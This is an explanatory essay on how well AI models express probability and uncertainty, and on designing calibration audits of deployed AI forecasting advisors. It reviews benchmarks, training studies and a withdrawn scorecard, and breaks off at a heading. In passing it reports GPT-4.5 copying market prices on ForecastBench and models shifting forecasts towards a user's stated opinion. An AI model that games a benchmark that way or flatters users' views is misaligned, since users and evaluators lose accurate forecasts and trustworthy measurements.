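The simplest way to test a model's choice of words is to tell it the probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and presented them as another system's estimates of the chance of an event, such as a catastrophic flood next year. The lists centred on values from 5% to 95% and varied in spread. For each list, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

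The models were mostly consistent. Six of the nine scored above 0.8 on consistency for likelihood, where 1 means always choosing the same phrase for the same list, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.

The word "miscalibrated" in the title is misleading for anyone interested in forecasts. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call a model calibrated if it uses stronger phrases for higher numbers. One version of their score is

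$$\frac{J}{J_{\max}}\times\sqrt{\frac{k}{7}}$$

To find $J$, the researchers compare every pair of lists that the model described with different phrases. They award one point if the stronger phrase went with the higher number and half a point for a tie. $J_{\max}$ is the most points the model could have scored, and $k$ is how many of the seven phrases it used. The scoring depends only on the order of the phrases and doesn't use outcomes, so a model could call a 15% chance "likely" and a 25% chance "very likely" without losing any points.

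GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best were two Qwen models, at 0.78 and 0.70. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also checked the phrases against published ranges, including those of the IPCC, which is closer to testing whether readers would get the right number. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and seven of the other models by 24 to 41 points. Most of those seven were small, with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The poor likelihood scores are therefore weak evidence about large commercial models, and GPT-5.4, the only one in the study, did well.

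No model scored above 0.40 for describing uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, but the test may have been unreasonable. For probabilities near 50%, the standard deviation was about 7 points in the most spread-out lists and under 2 points in the tightest. An analyst who could estimate a risk to within about 7 points would be unlikely to call it "completely uncertain". The models mostly said "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", which was arguably sensible, but they lost marks for the phrases they left out. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, always in the right order, could score no more than 0.53. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues accept that some of this caution may be appropriate.

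*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tests models that have to judge their own answers without being given a probability, as advisors usually must. The researchers asked hard factual questions, converted the confidence expressed in each answer to a number, and compared it with whether the answer was right. They ran the test once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer sounded more confident than an incorrect one, and guessing would score 0.50.

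| Model | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, told to hedge | Discrimination, plain | Discrimination, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The converter's typical error of about 7 points is far too small to explain the gaps. One added instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's error by more than half, so the model evidently had useful information about its own reliability that its plain answers didn't convey. The same instruction had little effect on GPT-5. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* warns that a model's expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what it knows. An audit of an advisor therefore applies only to the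 instructions the developer was using at the time, because new instructions could change the result even if the model stayed the same.

### Training a model to hedge faithfully

A developer can also train a model to hedge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, which they measure by asking the model the same question several times. The model counts as confident if it names Woody Allen as a film's director in nearly every answer, and as uncertain if it names a different person each time.

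Researchers sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and calculated, for each answer, the share of the others that did not contradict it. They converted that share into a probability phrase using a table based on the studies that Vogel and colleagues had pooled. A second model rewrote the answer to include the phrase, and the researchers trained the original model on the rewritten answers. The trained model could then hedge without first answering the question ten times.

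The faithfulness score is 1 when the hedges match the model's consistency and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when told to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy on the same questions fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. Training with a different set of phrases worked just as well, scoring 0.80.

Some of the resulting sentences are odd. The table assigns "impossible" and "almost impossible" to answers that agree with fewer than a fifth of the others, and more than half of the trained model's answers fell into those groups. One answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This is faithful, but a user who asked who directed the film would wonder why the model mentioned Michell.

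Hedges that faithfully reflect a model's own uncertainty can also be badly calibrated. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain, and Eikema and colleagues say that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. They see accuracy as the job of other training and faithful hedging as the job of theirs. Users need both, but comparing a model's words with its own repeated answers can only check whether the hedging is faithful.

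### Judging a text by what its readers predict

Band and colleagues trained a model on the predictions its readers make. They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one summary and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. Training on such summaries taught Llama to express some uncertainty.

In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. If there are only two possible answers and the paragraph's main claim has a 60% chance of being right, a paragraph that leads the reader to assign that claim 60% earns −0.67 on average, while one that leads the reader to assign it 90% earns −0.98. Llama therefore earns the highest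 average reward by leading the reader to the right probabilities, whatever words it uses.

Band and colleagues' model was much better calibrated than a version trained only to be accurate, and at least about as accurate. This was true for both human and simulated readers. They had trained the model on trivia, but the improvement carried over to science questions and short biographies.

The model often stated its confidence as a number, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence", so the results are weaker evidence about probability words. When the researchers scored the biographies claim by claim, the trained models were more accurate partly because they made less precise claims. An advisor audited in the same way could improve its score by predicting "some disruption" at the port instead of a strike. Asking readers a specific question guards against this, because a paragraph about "some disruption"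 does little to help them estimate the probability of a strike.

Yeh and colleagues rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. They collected hedging phrases, had a model put each one into sentences that nobody could check, and asked three small models how confident the sentences sounded. The scores gave them a distribution for each phrase. To rewrite an answer, they estimate how confident it sounds or how consistent the model is. They correct this estimate by raising the odds to a power, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts, but also multiply the result by a constant. With a power of 0.5 and a constant of 1, for example, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1).

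Yeh and colleagues learned the power and the constant from 30% of the questions in each test and used the rest to measure the improvement. The method then finds the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected distribution, and a model uses those phrases to rewrite the answer.

Rewriting cut the calibration error by 38% to 59% on average, depending on the test and the measure of confidence. But the same three small models also scored how confident the rewritten answers sounded. They were versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen, and close relatives of all three were among the four worst models in the round-trip test. Yeh and colleagues checked the panel against sentences scored by people, but the rewritten answers were about real facts, and a model's own estimate of whether a claim is true can affect its score for how confident the claim sounds. A test with human readers would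 therefore be more convincing.

Parts of an answer that contain no hedge can also raise readers' confidence in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people estimated accuracy more realistically and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

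A conversion table would miss this effect because it gives "likely" the same number in a one-line answer and at the end of five persuasive paragraphs, though the longer answer may leave users more confident. So would a panel of readers who see only the sentence containing the forecast. To find out what users take from an advisor's answer, an auditor has to show readers the whole answer and ask what they now believe, rather than what the author seemed to mean.

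### From known facts to future events

Nearly all the tests of models' own hedging use questions that already have an answer. In "Woody Allen probably directed it," the word "probably" expresses doubt about the model's memory, which someone could resolve by looking the film up. Nobody can yet look up the answer to a forecast such as "The bill will probably pass." A model that has learned when its memory is unreliable could hedge well on questions about known facts and still be unable to estimate how often bills pass.

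The usual measure of a model's uncertainty, how often its repeated answers agree, can also fail for forecasts. Suppose a model's best estimate of the chance of a port strike is 20%. If a user asks whether there will be a strike, "no" is the sensible answer, and the model may give it ten times out of ten. The method of Eikema and colleagues would count this agreement as certainty and train the model to write that there will certainly be no strike. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask the model for the probability itself or train it on the outcomes of past forecasts.

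The flood forecasts in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* concern the future, but the researchers made up the probabilities, and there were no real floods to check them against. A closer test would ask an advisor for forecasts on hundreds of unsettled questions, in prose in one conversation and as numbers in another, and have readers infer probabilities from the prose. If the advisor's numbers proved accurate and the readers' numbers did not, the wording would be at fault. If both were poor, better wording alone would not be enough. The advisor's numbers are easier to collect than the readers', and researchers have already scored many such forecasts against real events.

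## Live scoring of AI forecasters

By December 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as the best people, at least on clearly worded questions that asked for a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports this result for one live test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, went further in November and said that AI forecasters now match or outdo top humans on traditional questions. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems built by forecasting startups. Alexander puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which far more people ask for advice, about six months behind.

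In a live test, forecasters commit to probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. Much of the evidence comes from two projects, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, which find their questions and human opponents in different ways.

### ForecastBench

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a forecasting test with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them by filling templates with figures from public datasets. One such question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

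*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives developers the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due, which is too little time for people to answer them all by hand. If a system skips a question, the benchmark fills in 50% for a dataset question and the market's forecast for a market question. Karger and colleagues accept that the second rule may seem generous, but without it a developer could gain an advantage just by copying prices from the market's website.

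The basic score is the Brier score. A question about Mars may take years to resolve, so until then the original design scores each forecast by its squared distance from the market's latest probability. This is a sensible stopgap for ranking systems, but it measures agreement with other forecasters, and a calibration audit has to compare forecasts with actual outcomes.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their scores for question difficulty. The adjustment penalizes a bad forecast less on a hard question than on an easy one. For market questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill.

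The leaderboard shows the result as a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100\%$$

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. An index of 70% does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right. For a single question, the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, so Kučinskas and colleagues are not quite right that forecasters maximise their expected index by reporting what they believe. The problem fades as the number of questions grows.

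Another weakness of market questions is that systems on one of the two leaderboards see the market's forecast before they answer, and some just repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the market's exactly. Copying a well-calibrated market makes a model look well calibrated, but it is little evidence of what the model would do when a user asks about something that has no market.

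### The parity claim

In October 2025, superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The closest system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest gap.

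The human forecasts are also old. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the newer systems have answered different ones. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions, so it is compared with the superforecasters through other models that have questions in common with each. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

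Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises further objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest deadlines. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The objection about deadlines matters more for an audit, because a system that is well calibrated about next month could be badly calibrated about next year.

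### FutureEval

FutureEval avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions at the same time. Metaculus's question writers draft the questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. According to Metaculus, a question opened every two hours, day and night, in the spring 2026 tournament, and the bots had an hour and a half to answer. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered about a third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, but the bots could not see their forecasts.

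Metaculus voided 30 of the 327 questions (9%), which is close to its historical rate, so even professional question writers produce some questions that can't be resolved.

The ten bots with the best results on the questions that the professionals did not receive form the bot team. This stops luck on the shared questions from deciding who gets into the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bot team scores

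$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to that outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals say 80% and the bots say 70%. The bots score −13.4 if the event happens and +40.5 if it doesn't. If 80% was the right probability, the bots' error of ten percentage points lowers their score by about 2.6 per question on average.

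| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals won, but by a margin that chance could easily produce. The interval is wide enough that the bot team could have been ten points off on every question or clearly better than the professionals. The change since spring is not statistically significant either.

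The bots did not steadily close the gap to the professionals over the series, but the tournaments also changed. Metaculus notes that the bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. The 2025 tournaments added numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the bots did especially badly on the multiple-choice questions, scoring −32.9 in the second quarter. The professionals had also learned to work as a team. Over the first four tournaments, a simple bot running GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96. Metaculus treats this as weak evidence that the other bots were improving, even as the gap to the professionals grew.

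The near-tie also involved only a select group. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four individual places. In spring, the best bot that used only a standard prompt and a news search ran on GPT-5.1 and came 18th of 173. An advisor that answers from a general-purpose model may perform more like that bot than like the winning team.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

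### What is known about calibration

None of these rankings measures calibration separately. A FutureEval score could be zero even if both teams gave 90% to events that happened only 70% of the time. The Brier score includes calibration error but combines it with discrimination.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured calibration separately. They asked models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and found the answers overconfident. They then tried several corrections. One was logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, which replaces a model's probability $f$ with

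$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Af+B)}}$$

The researchers chose $A$ and $B$ to fit 1,917 earlier questions. If $A$ were 4 and $B$ were −3, for example, 90% would become 65%, 50% would become 27% and 10% would become 7%. This formula can change a 50% forecast, unlike the one Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian forecasts, so it can also correct a forecaster who generally overestimates how likely events are.

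The table shows the effect on the original questions and on a second set from Kalshi. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap.

| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
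| Qwen3 32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3 8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

The correction cut Claude's calibration error by two-thirds but did not change its discrimination, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order. Before and after the correction, Claude gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't about 72% of the time. The human crowd did so 96% of the time on the same questions and had a Brier score of 0.061, but its calibration error was 0.055, worse than Claude's after the correction. The Brier score comparison favours the crowd because its forecasts include Polymarket prices up to the close of trading, when more news was available.

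On the Kalshi questions, the same kind of correction made calibration worse, probably because events happened more often there and a rule that had learned to lower probabilities lowered them too far. Recalibration also slightly raised the error of a model that another team had already trained on real outcomes, from 0.046 to 0.061 on the original questions. A correction learned from one kind of question therefore can't be relied on for another, and an AI advisor's users may change what they ask about from month to month.

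Dai and colleagues' own method worked better. It uses a small language model that takes both the question and the forecast as input and is trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes. On Kalshi, it cut the calibration error to about 0.06 for both Qwen models.

They also compared written probabilities with ones calculated from how much more likely a model was to answer "yes" than "no". The calculated probabilities were worse. For Llama, their calibration error was 0.265, against 0.119 for the written ones, because reasoning towards an answer tends to push the calculated probability towards 0 or 1. An auditor with access to a model's internal probabilities therefore won't necessarily get a better forecast from them than the one the model writes.

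These models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may be less overconfident. De Neufville still lists overconfidence among the flaws of current forecasting agents, but gives no measurements.

### Why answers leak into tests on past questions

Dai and colleagues tested the models on questions that had already resolved. This saves months of waiting, but the answers may already be in a model's training data. They tried to prevent this by using only outcomes from after that data ended. Karger and colleagues explain that such a cutoff may not be enough, because researchers usually estimate the date from a model's main training data. The estimate can be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer information.

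Outcomes can also leak through search, since an agent with web access may find an article from after the event or an older page that someone has since updated. Even a passing detail can reveal the answer, as when the question is whether a minister will resign and a biography refers to "the former minister".

A modest leak of answers can make a model appear to match superforecasters. Suppose GPT-4.5 scored its Brier score of 0.101 without any leaked answers. If it then learned the answers to one question in five and forecast those with certainty, its score would fall to 0.081, the same as the superforecasters'.

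Leaks can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to each of 50 events whose outcomes it hasn't seen, and 40 of them happen. It also gives 95% to each of 50 events whose outcomes it has seen, and all 50 happen. Overall, 90 of the 100 events happen, so the model appears overconfident by 5 percentage points, although it is overconfident by 15 points on the events whose outcomes it hadn't seen.

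Live tests prevent this because no source contains the answer yet. But they are slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, and a developer may have replaced the underlying model before the long-range questions resolve.

### What these records leave out

In ForecastBench and FutureEval, someone other than the AI forecaster chooses the questions, specifies what would count as an answer and requires a numerical forecast. When an AI advisor mentions in passing that a strike "looks unlikely", its reader gets no explicit question, criteria or number. A system could therefore do well in both tests and still use "unlikely" for probabilities anywhere from 5% to 45%.

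Nobody appears to have published an audit of the forecasts that AI systems volunteer in prose. The live records show that some systems can produce good probabilities when asked. This makes it more plausible that their prose forecasts could be well calibrated, but it is not direct evidence that they are.

Advice also contains many conditional forecasts, which the live tests largely avoid. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

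People who ask for advice often want to know what their own decision would cause, which is even harder to forecast. The importer who asks about early shipping wants to compare two futures, only one of which will happen. The institute is studying causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times. They can then check a single forecast against a frequency, which is impossible for a real strike. These tests do not show whether skill in the game carries over to the real world.

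Accuracy on ordinary topics may not carry over to questions about AI either. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one. One such error is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction are a sign of poor calibration on AI, and a good average over hundreds of other questions could hide it.

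### World Monitor's withdrawn scorecard

World Monitor, an open-source service that uses AI to make geopolitical and economic forecasts, is closer to a deployed advisor, although its forecasts come with probabilities. In July 2026 its founder published a scorecard of how the forecasts had turned out. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) describes a ledger that records each claim, its probability and what would resolve it, with no editing afterwards.

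World Monitor voided 92 of the 124 resolved forecasts (74%), leaving them unscored, because their criteria were too vague to judge cleanly. The voids included 76 of the 87 forecasts about infrastructure and 16 of the 37 on other subjects. Even perfect scoring of the remaining 32 could not have settled much, because the share of all 124 forecast events that happened could vary by 74 percentage points depending on how the voided ones turned out.

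In October 2026, an audit found three kinds of error in the scoring, and World Monitor withdrew the figures. The scorer had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some forecasts using a later probability than the one World Monitor first published. The withdrawn figures therefore can't be used to judge how accurate the forecasts were, but the errors are examples of how an automated audit can fail.

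Recording an outcome without the data that determine it can bias a calibration result in either direction. Counting a forecast twice gives it extra weight and makes the sample look larger than it is.

Replacing an early probability with a later one usually makes the forecaster look more accurate. Suppose a system first gives an event a 60% chance, lowers this to 10% as the deadline approaches, and the event doesn't happen. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.36 and the last has a score of 0.01. A record that contained only the last forecast would not show the larger error to someone who had acted on the first.

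Habib's post had promised that forecasts would keep their original probabilities, so a published method does not prove that the software follows it. World Monitor deserves some credit for publishing its void rate and leaving the post up with a correction, since, according to Habib, most companies that sell AI predictions publish no such record. The errors could still have harmed the company's own work, because the July post had reported overconfidence in the middle of the scale and made fixing it an engineering goal. The withdrawn figures can't show whether the forecasts were overconfident or the scorer only made them look that way, and a developer who adjusted the system to fit those figures might have made good forecasts worse.

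## Designing an audit of a deployed AI advisor

World Monitor's scorecard failed even though its forecasts came with probabilities. Prose forecasts leave more room for error, and research on AI forecasting mostly leaves them out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers predictions that researchers can check with explicit scoring rules and excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". Much of what an AI advisor tells its users is such commentary until someone makes it scorable.

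### The procedure

1. Sample conversations at random from everything the advisor told users in a set period, because complaints and widely shared answers would include too many failures.
2. Log each answer when the advisor gives it, with the question, the date and the version of the system, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these later.
3. Extract the forecasts by a written rule that covers deadlines, conditions and repeats, so that the auditor cannot choose the ones that suit a verdict.
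4. Ask several readers to impute a probability to each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, because hindsight could change how they read it.
5. Freeze the conversion table and give a dated copy to an outsider before the first outcome arrives, because a table chosen later can produce almost any result.
6. Have judges decide the outcomes without seeing the advisor's wording or the readers' numbers, so that neither influences a close call.
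7. Score the forecasts, and compare them with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, because easy questions flatter everyone.
8. Publish how many forecasts dropped out at each stage and why, because the ones that are hard to score may also be the worst.

The importer's forecast was "If the talks continue, a strike at the port looks unlikely this autumn." The extraction rule might turn this into "Dockworkers at the port stop work for at least one full day before 1 December", on condition that the talks continue. Five readers see the advisor's whole answer and impute probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Their median is 20%, which is also the table's value for "unlikely" if the auditor uses the median from Kucharski's quiz. If the talks continue, the forecast scores 0.04 if there is no strike and 0.64 if there is one. If the talks collapse first, the forecast is void.

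The auditor should calculate one set of scores from the table and another from the readers' numbers. The table scores show clearly how well each word is calibrated, while the readers' scores also reflect the surrounding text. If the two sets differ, that text is probably changing what users understand.

If an auditor asks the developer afterwards what the advisor's vaguer words were supposed to mean, the answer could be influenced by what happened. Lehner and colleagues suspect that intelligence analysts remember "may occur" as meaning more than 50% if the event happened and less than 50% if it didn't. The researchers think this is an honest mistake, which makes it harder to guard against.

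Auditors should publish results that users can apply to the advisor's next answer. Lehner and colleagues imagine a policymaker who complains of being misled and asks why anyone should trust the agency's next estimate. The agency can't answer that by reviewing the failed forecast, but with an audited record it could reply that events it gives a "very small chance" happen about 10% of the time.

### What a thousand judgments can show

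Suppose an auditor extracts 1,000 judgments and loses as many as the Canadian audit did. About 390 remain to be scored. Spread evenly over seven probability words, that is about 56 forecasts per word. If the table converts a word to 80%, the 95% margin of error for the observed frequency is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{56}}\approx 0.10$$

If "very likely" means 80%, anywhere from 70% to 90% of the events a perfectly calibrated advisor calls "very likely" could happen by chance. An auditor could therefore detect an advisor whose "very likely" events happen half the time, but couldn't tell a rate of 80% from 75%.

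The table below shows the effect of a larger sample. The last column applies when the forecasts come in groups of ten, each on a single subject, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in a group.

| Judgments extracted | Scored | Per word | Margin, independent forecasts | Margin, grouped forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 | 56 | 10 points | 18 points |
| 2,500 | 975 | 139 | 7 points | 11 points |
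| 4,400 | 1,716 | 245 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 12,000 | 4,680 | 669 | 3 points | 5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many forecasts. Extra conversations are easy to collect from a busy advisor, but people must infer a probability from each added forecast and check its outcome. A sensible first audit might extract about 2,500 judgments. That would leave roughly enough forecasts for each probability word to give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point error, provided the forecasts are independent.

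Real advisors won't use the seven words equally often. If "likely" makes up 150 of the 390 forecasts, its margin of error falls to about 6 points and the margins for rarer words grow. The auditor can sample more answers that contain the rarer words, as long as they select those answers by wording alone and give them less weight in the overall score.

### Models that change during the audit

Many forecasts take months to resolve, and the model that made them may no longer be available by then. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT fifteen days later, on 13 February. If GPT-4o generated a forecast in January 2026 that a recession was unlikely that year, the forecast would resolve more than ten months after the model's scheduled removal. Developers who use OpenAI's API often get more notice. OpenAI gave them about six months'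 notice that it would shut down several image models on 1 December 2026, but one of those models had a name dated 16 December 2025, so it would have lasted less than a year.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly an audit can go out of date. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The replacements also preferred these founders, to varying degrees.

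These tests measured bias, and calibration may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, an old audit could still be evidence that a new version is overconfident, but not of how much. Combining versions would hide such changes, while separating them makes each sample smaller. If three versions shared the 390 scored forecasts, each would have about 19 forecasts per word and a margin of 18 points.

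The same model name can refer to different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Facchini recommends attaching a version record to every response and repeating the audit when the model changes. For an AI advisor, that record should also cover the developer's instructions and search tools, since a change to either can alter how forecasts are worded.

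An auditor can check for changes in the advisor without waiting for outcomes by asking it the same set of, say, 200 questions about the future every week. If "unlikely" becomes "probably not" or "possible" across many answers, the advisor's earlier calibration record may no longer apply. Some variation is normal, so the auditor should first measure it by asking the same version the questions twice. In a 2023 comparison that *A Calibrated Instrument* cites, repeated answers from the same version of a model differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. News can also change the answers, so some questions should describe invented situations and supply all the facts.

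Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit, and that they gave less notice than they had promised in both cases that could be checked. New York City nevertheless accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. An audit of forecasts would be more useful if it expired when the advisor's version changed instead of after a fixed time.

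### One event, many answers

If thousands of users ask about the same recession, the scorer should count it as one event and divide its weight among the answers. Otherwise 300 answers about a recession would count 300 times as much as one answer about a by-election. A second figure could weight every answer equally to show how often users received a good forecast. That figure matters to the public, but one surprising event could dominate it.

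Collecting more forecasts on the same few subjects soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2 within each subject, even a million forecasts about ten subjects provide no more information than 50 independent ones. Covering more subjects, countries and months is therefore better than collecting more answers about this month's news.

Repeated questions help reveal whether the answer depends on the user's wording. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out simple tests. Two paraphrases of a question should get the same probability, and the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues ran the second test on GPT-5.1 with web search. The root-mean-square gap between the sums and 100% was about 22 points. It was about 28 points on questions from prediction markets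 and 13 on questions from datasets.

Part of the inconsistency was random variation between answers. Averaging ten runs of each question cut a combined measure of such inconsistencies by about 42%. But a user normally gets one answer, so the audit should score single answers rather than averages.

The user's opinion may also affect the forecast. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that models lean towards a user's view when the user claims expertise or writes emotionally. In its own experiment, models answer factual questions presented with no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect one. An auditor could adapt this design by asking about the port strike neutrally, then adding "I'm sure there will be a strike" or "I'm sure they'll settle". If the advisor moves from "unlikely" to "quite possible" without new evidence, its calibration depends on the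 opinion the user states.

None of these tests measures accuracy, and an advisor that gave every event a 50% chance would pass them all. But the auditor can get results from them on the first day, without waiting for events to resolve.

### Advice that changes the outcome

Users can often change the outcomes of forecasts about their own affairs, whereas an importer who reads that a strike is unlikely can't do much to cause or prevent one. Suppose an advisor tells 100 people that their visa applications will probably fail, and 70% would fail if sent unchanged. Forty people fix the problems, which cuts their risk of failure to 20%. On average, 42 of the 60 unchanged applications and 8 of the 40 corrected ones fail, for a total of 50. The advisor looks overconfident by 20 points, although its forecasts were right for applications sent unchanged.

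Lehner and colleagues proposed a test in which judges sort forecasts by whether they affected events. This would be difficult for an AI advisor because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, conversation logs show what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. It is simpler to separate forecasts about events that users could influence from forecasts about events they couldn't, and to base the main calibration result on the second group. The auditor can also ask the advisor for some forecasts that no user will see. These forecasts can't affect what users do, but the advisor may write differently when no real user is asking.

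Excluding personal forecasts makes the audit less representative, perhaps seriously. People ask whether a landlord will return a deposit or an employer will accept a counter-offer, and often only the user learns the outcome. Follow-up surveys can recover some outcomes, but people who received bad advice may be more likely to reply. For example, an advisor might give each of 100 such events an 80% chance, and 80 might happen. If 60% of the users whose event didn't happen reply, but only 30% of the others do, the survey will show that the event happened in 24 of 36 cases, or 67%.

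### Private conversations

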